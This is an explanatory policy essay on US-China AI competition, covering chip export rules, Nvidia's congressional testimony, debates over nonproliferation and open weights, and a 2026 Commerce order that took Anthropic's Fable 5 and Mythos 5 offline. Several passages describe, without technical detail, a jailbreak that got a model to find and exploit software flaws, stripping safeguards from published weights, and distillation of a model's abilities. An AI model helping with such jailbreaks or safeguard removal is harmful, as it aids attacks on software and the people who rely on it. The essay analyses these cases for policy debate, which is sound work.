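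Export restrictions also denied China less than they seemed to, because a company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* traces this to October 2023, when officials barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. The administration's 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left the question open. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

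### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department moved to close the rental route on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later. It requires a licence for chips for data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between sites. The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips. Centres already above the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence.

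Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials said the risk of chips being diverted to China was higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies can qualify for an exemption. This preserves some of the market-share policy, because an American cloud company can keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

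The rule also exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Commerce Department said these systems did not pose the same threat to national security. In 2022, a Chinese online retailer seeking advanced chips faced a presumption of denial regardless of how it planned to use them. Officials were now trying to separate ordinary commercial computing from the training of powerful models.

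The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after the government had stopped enforcing it. More controversially, officials claimed that supplying chips to be rented to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to control such access.

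The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The next day, China's commerce ministry said that it firmly opposed the measures and that they disrupted normal trade and global supply chains.

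### Huang's resignation, his testimony and the defence bill

Huang had resigned four days before the rule appeared. *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes his resignation to revelations of extramarital affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that she used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

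Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, saying it had consulted senior officials and saw no risk to national security. Trump had lobbied for his return. Huang denied that the president had pressured the board.

On 1 December Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, without saying that they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). But two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

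Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but had stopped selling to it after it obstructed some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that he had never given the businesswoman sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy. The Justice Department is investigating the suspected smuggling. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

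Shortly before the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include three export-control bills in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that leaders of both chambers had already approved the bills.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips.
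- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict more of the chipmaking tools they sell to China, and direct the administration to impose controls on foreign suppliers after a period of negotiation.

As of early December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, though it had passed one every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had already softened the Match Act. The revised version requires companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier version would have banned them from doing.

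Trump had already said that China should not have Blackwells, so the AI Overwatch Act would partly write his position into law. The larger change is that Congress would help decide. The Business Times describes the act as treating advanced chip sales more like arms sales, which Congress can block. A president could then no longer offer Blackwells to Beijing during trade talks and arrange the licences afterwards. But the president would still control the agencies that enforce the law, and members of both parties think the export agency has too few experts.

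Nvidia also changed its position on tracking chips. An industry group that included the company had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of the hearings, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own software, which can report where chips are.

### What decided between selling and withholding?

Beliefs about how soon very powerful AI will arrive help to explain why Trump's officials were more willing than Biden's to sell chips to China. Sriram Krishnan had dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction, and a short lead is worth less if AGI is not close. But these beliefs do not explain why the same administration banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it in July, and they do not easily explain the November 2026 rule. The official announcement of that rule seems to use "super intelligence (SI)" simply as a replacement for "AI", and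 it repeats the commitment to spreading American technology worldwide.

Nvidia's access to the president fits the decisions of 2025 better. The company also stood to lose sales in 2022, but the Biden administration restricted its best chips anyway. By 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could make his case directly to the president. Huang has acknowledged a $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom, which Meeks says came months before the H200 approval. The timing does not show that the donation bought the decision, and Nvidia's access had limits. Trump never approved Blackwell sales, and he supported Huang's return a week after his own administration had tightened the rules.

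Trade talks explain some of the same decisions. The H20 ban came during a trade war, and GZERO Media thinks Trump backed down in that war because China retaliated effectively. The two countries reached a truce that autumn, and the H200 approval soon followed. Yet the administration issued the November 2026 rule on the day Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The Korea Times notes that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings. If talks can be a reason to loosen controls or to tighten them, they cannot by themselves explain which he chose.

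The scandal probably affected the timing of the November rule more than its content. Officials are unlikely to have drafted the rule's 132 pages in the four days after Huang's resignation. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had already reported a move to put the three chip bills into the defence bill. The scandal weakened Nvidia, the most effective opponent of restriction, and put Lutnick under pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly led criticism of Lutnick's enforcement, and the Treasury then helped write the rule. This fits the bureaucratic explanation, in which policy changes when authority moves between agencies.

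Belief in a race was common to all these decisions, so it cannot explain why they differed, but it did affect how people argued for them. Huang had defended sales as a way for America to win. Opening the hearing on 3 December, Scott demanded restriction for the same reason, saying the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

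## What does the race argument do to proposals to restrict AI models?

Politicians and companies have cited the race with China both to keep the best AI models from foreigners and to oppose safety rules for the American firms that build them. These two uses conflicted in June 2026, when the Trump administration used export law to require a licence for two models ten days after issuing an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Both models were offline for 18 days.

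### Whom would nonproliferation exclude?

The best-known case for AI nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They want to keep terrorists and rogue states from getting the most dangerous capabilities, especially help with making biological weapons and attacking critical infrastructure. They do not include China among these actors. They expect the great powers to build advanced AI anyway and to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them lasting dominance.

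They propose three kinds of protection:

- Compute security: governments would license exports of advanced chips and keep track of where the chips are, much as they account for enriched uranium.
- Information security: developers would guard model weights against hackers and disloyal employees.
- AI security: developers would build safeguards into their models and check who their customers are. A verified biologist might get answers about a dangerous virus that an anonymous user would not.

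Rival powers might share this aim because a terrorist with an engineered virus would threaten China as much as the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that such cooperation is possible during an arms race, although the United States and the Soviet Union both made exceptions for useful partners. AI adds a difficulty that the treaty's sponsors did not face, because Chinese companies gain users all over the world by publishing their model weights.

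### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nonproliferation would fail and do damage in the meantime. Many people know how to build capable models, and the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling, so governments would have to police more and more developers. The attempt would also concentrate AI in a few companies, where a single leak or failure would matter more. A model's own safeguards cannot catch every misuse either, because a marketer and a fraudster can make the same request for a persuasive email.

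Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against attackers who have AI. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and programmers can use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She observes that a new capability is expensive at first, so only a few companies have it, and then becomes cheap and widespread. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare.

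Much of this disagreement is about whether defenders can adapt before a capability spreads. A software company can send out a fix within days, but a hospital may run old software for years, and a country cannot quickly improve the ventilation in all its public buildings. If defenders need three years and a capability spreads in three months, resilience will come too late unless someone slows the spread. Where defenders can adapt quickly, burdensome controls may not be worth having.

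### How long does a capability stay scarce?

Nonproliferation works only if dangerous capabilities depend on something scarce. Advanced chips are scarce, but a given capability needs fewer of them each year. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $3 million three years later. Chip controls could keep a new capability from a small group for a while, but probably not permanently.

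Open-weight models shorten the delay, because their users do not have to train a model themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. That figure comes from general tests of ability, so a dangerous skill might spread faster or more slowly.

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 produced evidence about one such skill, finding and exploiting flaws in software. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), other models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, is better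 than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both claims, but if both are right, only routine skills had spread by then.

Safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove them. Closed models are better protected, but Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent every "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards.

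Less evidence supports the premise that rival powers will cooperate. China's commerce ministry defended its October 2026 draft controls on AI technology by citing malicious actors, which suggests some common ground. But a government can fear terrorists and still want everyone to use its own companies' models.

Withholding a model can still give defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and repair their own vulnerabilities, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The public got Fable 5 two months later. The company's restriction created an adaptation buffer of the kind Toner describes, though two months would help a software company much more than a hospital.

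### Should American companies publish their weights?

Someone who believes in the race can argue for or against restricting open-weight models. Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military can use any weights that an American company publishes, but if the company doesn't publish them, the rest of the world may build on Chinese models instead.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military use. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American national-security agencies and argued that American open models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones did.

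The fear of helping China led mostly to proposals. In May 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier to restrict exports of AI models, but Congress did not pass it. The Diffusion Rule included a short-lived control on model weights, but it exempted weights that had been published. The fear of losing customers had more influence on policy. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, partly for their geostrategic value. OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019 the following month, although it had said that spring, before the plan appeared, that it intended to do so.

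Chinese open-weight models have become popular with developers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that their share on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. These figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the share of the whole market is probably much lower. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

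Graylin and Rosenwasser blame American restrictions for some of this. The day after the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download it and run it anywhere. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order. That may be true of the advertising, but large models take longer than two days to train. Chinese models had already been gaining users for more than a year, and the order gave foreign buyers another reason to choose a model that no government can switch off.

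The market-share argument is stronger for open-weight models than for chips. A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip cannot copy it and may not be able to buy the next one. If the company downloads a model's weights instead, it can copy them and keep them forever, and the American developer can no longer withhold them. Publishing weights can therefore spread American technology without giving Washington any leverage.

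### What happened about distillation?

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In 2026 American companies treated distillation mainly as a problem of catching those responsible. Anthropic accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from its Claude models. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reports that the company also built a defence into Fable 5, which passes some requests that look like distillation to a less capable model.

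The White House publicly accused Chinese groups of large-scale distillation that spring and said it would share information with American developers. Officials had no obvious export rule to apply, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the answers go to what looks like an ordinary customer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could treat access as an export because access makes distillation possible. It also gives a good reason to doubt this, which is that the deemed-export rules do not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

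The race argument supports strict measures against distillation, since distillation lets a follower cheaply obtain part of the research the leader paid for. These measures also inconvenience ordinary customers. For example, a researcher who sends a model thousands of similar questions to test it may look much like a competitor trying to copy it.

### How the race became an argument against safety rules

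Opponents of domestic regulation argue that each rule slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Google and OpenAI had also asked the federal government to protect them from state laws, and OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily on national security in exchange.

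California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was an earlier test. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut down models under their control, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included weapons attacks with mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

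In an August 2024 letter opposing the bill, OpenAI said that California's engineers and entrepreneurs might leave, and that Congress, not a state, should make rules that affect American competitiveness and national security. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, because it covered any company that did business in California. He also had supporters with security experience, including John Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre.

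The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. Opponents had used the race argument, but Newsom's stated reasons were different, so it is hard to tell whether the argument affected the outcome. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026.

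### Three assumptions behind deregulation

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for the sake of speed makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

The American lead in AI may not last. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in user ratings in January 2024, but by only 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

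These figures overstate how far China had caught up. The best models were already scoring close to the maximum on MMLU, which left little room for a large gap. The figures also end more than a year before Mythos 5. And a lead can last even if every advance is soon copied, because a leader that keeps improving stays six months ahead of a follower that takes six months to copy each advance. Some people in the industry expect AI to speed up AI research, in which case a short lead could grow. Abiri therefore offers strong evidence that a lead would be temporary, but not that it would be useless.

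The race argument assumes that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption and argues that good rules can even speed companies up. After Congress gave American drug regulators more resources and fixed deadlines, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

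Most of this evidence compares good regulation with bad, but opponents of AI rules are comparing regulation with none. A 9.9-month drug review, for example, is still a delay compared with no review. Firms that complete a supervised trial may also have been better firms to begin with. One survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI rules actually asked investors about digital assets.

Since 2023 China has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Chinese companies therefore do face rules, although reviewers are largely concerned with political content. The reviews also delay releases. Baidu waited about six months to release its ERNIE Bot, which is a long time if leads last only months. Before issuing the 2023 rules, China dropped a requirement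 for every service to get a licence in advance, and some scholars think competition with the United States was one reason.

Abiri thinks that winning the AI race would make a country less safe overall, contrary to what the race argument assumes. In the near term, he expects lightly regulated AI to help people who spread disinformation or attack computer networks. Later, he fears it will help small groups make biological weapons, and that companies will eventually deploy systems nobody can control. All of these would harm a country's own citizens, whoever won the race.

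The best reply uses Abiri's own evidence about how quickly AI spreads. If a foreign laboratory can publish an equally capable model within months, an American rule against releasing such a model delays the danger only that long, while American companies lose sales. This reply is much stronger against rules that keep a model off the market than against rules that require developers to protect their weights, test for dangerous abilities and report accidents, because those precautions are useful whatever China does.

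SB 1047 would have required a written safety plan and an annual audit, which would not have cost much for a company spending $100 million on a model. The cost of lawsuits over "reasonable care" was harder to estimate, and the threat of them might have made companies reluctant to publish weights, since they could not control what others did with them. The race argument was a fair reason to look closely at this liability, but not a good one for rejecting the safety plan and audit requirements.

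### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

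Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic needed a licence before sending either model to any foreign country or giving any foreign national access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

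Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

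Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in those countries could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what had prompted the fear. Anthropic learned only by word of mouth that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and later traced that worry to the Amazon researchers' report.

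The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said someone had essentially asked the model to read some code and repair its flaws, which security staff do every day. Anthropic's later tests on other models support its account of what the report contained, but the company ran them itself. The government has published no technical evidence.

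It is also unclear how the government reached its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that officials had evaluated the risk and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House beforehand. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Kessler added that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

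### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the order did not forbid Americans to use them. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Checking passports at sign-up would not have solved the problem, because companies build models into their own software. An American company's account may serve an engineer in Toronto or an automated program that anyone on the staff can use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers that they might themselves be making deemed exports if foreign employees accessed the models indirectly.

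Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. This is exaggerated, because many foreign-born people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

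On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to the order in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked what evidence he had, whether open-weight models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the process the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

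### How the order ended

The government gave way in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The more dangerous version of the model came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

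On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to DW, Lutnick linked the withdrawal to Anthropic's promises, which included looking for security problems proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

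Other companies noticed. On the day of the first exemption, OpenAI, at the government's request, released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The executive order of 2 June had described this kind of early access as voluntary. When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would happen if the next company did not volunteer, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

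### Was it nonproliferation or strategic denial?

The order had features of both policies and does not fit either one well.

| | Nonproliferation | Strategic denial | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Dangerous users of any nationality | Users in China or another rival | Barred all foreign nationals, including allies |
| Comparable models | Face the same limits | Face the same limits if the rival could use them | Left them on the market |
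| What ends the control | Better safeguards | The rival catches up, or the rivalry fades | Accepted better safeguards and promises of cooperation |

Nonproliferation best explains how the restriction on Fable 5 ended. The government accepted a new safeguard, and the public in most of the world could use the model again from 1 July. A safeguard does nothing to preserve a lead over China, so a government set on denying China the technology would have had no reason to accept one. BIS was also not especially strict with China at the time. By July it had gone about nine months without adding anyone to the Entity List, its longest pause since 2008.

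But nonproliferation does not explain why the order restricted access by nationality. An American criminal can misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign one can, yet the order did not restrict Americans. The reason is probably that export law lets officials control foreigners' access but not Americans'. The language of leadership returned near the end of the dispute, when a Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security.

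A third reading is that the government was regulating safety at home with the only strong tool it had. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The article concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release an advanced model. Kessler's answer about the next company also supports this reading. Some critics also suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order.

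On this reading, the race argument helped keep Congress and the White House from setting up an ordinary licensing system, with published standards and a right of appeal, but it did not prevent regulation. Officials who wanted to stop a release used national-security law instead. The result was harsher than California's SB 1047, which would have required a safety plan and an audit, whereas the Commerce Department's order led to a worldwide shutdown within hours. CEPA notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

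### Does export law reach a model on a server?

Fable 5 users send questions and get answers over the internet, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access.

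The government had other arguments available. Rozenshtein thinks export law most clearly covers the weights, but controlling them would affect only employees who handle them. He also suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify restricting those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the model's safeguards could not reliably block them, which the two sides disputed.

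The encryption controls of the 1990s also affected Americans, but Netscape could export a weaker version of its browser. Anthropic could offer its users older models, but it had no version of Fable 5 that the government considered safe to export, because officials had not said what would make it safe.

William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls in the 1990s, doubts that any safeguard will settle such disputes for good. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls push buyers towards foreign substitutes, while loose controls eventually let the technology reach China and Russia. He has seen the same problem with night-vision equipment, satellites, powerful computers and encryption. An order against a deployed model gives foreign customers even more reason to switch to substitutes, because they lose a service they already depend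 on. The order could not affect copies of Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws.

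## Are the United States and China in an arms race, and does saying so create one?

The United States and China are competing hard over AI, but public evidence does not show that the Chinese government is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the Americans do. Nor has anyone shown that the two countries' military spending on AI meets Scharre's definition of an arms race. Talk of a race could still help start one, depending largely on what each government would do if it were sure the other was holding back.

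### What China appears to want

The AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, is China's fullest statement of its national AI strategy. As Transformer points out, it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its main aim is to spread AI through as many industries as possible to boost the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, refers to general AI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than an endpoint.

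Company funding seems to fit this picture. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, a step that Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

However, a laboratory that cannot get advanced chips may spend as little as one that does not want them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to put everything into computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. The chip shortage is partly due to American export controls. The spending figures are therefore better evidence of China's means than of its intentions.

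Other evidence suggests greater Chinese ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In May 2024 the state announced a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry, its third in a decade, according to Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. In October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argued that AI did not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's draft export controls on large models, from the same month, are a step toward such controls.

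The military evidence is weaker. American claims in 2022 about weapons design, and the later adaptation of a Meta model by researchers linked to the Chinese military, suggest that China's military wants AI, but they don't show how fast its spending is growing. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 30 percent a year, but this is a very small part of the military budget. Without comparable Chinese figures, nobody can tell whether each side is increasing its spending in response to the other.

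The evidence suggests that China wants to use AI widely and make its own chips, and that some of its companies want to develop AGI, but it does not show a national project to reach AGI first.

### Is the race a fiction?

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, makes the best-known case that the United States and China are not in a race to AGI. His core argument, quoted in *The three main doctrines*, is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost exclusively from the West. He argues that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies, a view summarised in the title of his later article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

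Many influential Americans disagree. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party already sees AI as a geopolitical race and is giving its companies the money and freedom to win it. But a government that wanted AI mainly for its factories would probably fund it generously too.

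A stronger reply is that China's aims could change. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. If he is right, plans from 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to what China will do once AGI looks close. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about the present cannot refute this forecast, although the forecast implies that China was not yet racing in 2024.

With current methods, China would find it hard to hide an AI race the way the United States hid its work on the atomic bomb. The largest training projects need enormous data centres, which foreign governments can see from satellites and trace through purchases of chips and electricity. A small research programme, however, might well escape notice.

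China could also end up near the front without a national plan to win. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that the winner takes all, because a recent batch of Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month, so no laboratory kept its lead for long. Lawfare similarly objects that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to followers. If so, both countries can compete for decades without either winning.

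### How predicting a race can start one

The worry that race talk could be self-fulfilling is older than the chip controls. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely. They also accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announced aim of leading the world in AI.

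Werner explains how American talk of an AI race could influence Beijing. AI companies warn of Chinese dominance to win over officials in Washington, but China's leaders hear them too. If those leaders believe that the loser will be permanently subject to the winner, they have reason to catch up or to stop the United States, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan. Americans would take either response as proof that they had been right about China.

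A simple game shows when this can happen. Two governments each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival races. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is below one third. If a government thinks its rival has a 20 percent chance of racing, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50 percent, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5.

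Suppose that each government initially sees a 20 percent chance that the other will race, and both hold back. Speeches in Washington then persuade Beijing that the chance of an American race is 50 percent. Racing is now Beijing's better choice, even though nothing has changed in any American laboratory. When Washington notices Beijing racing, it races too. The speeches then appear to have been right, and each side ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

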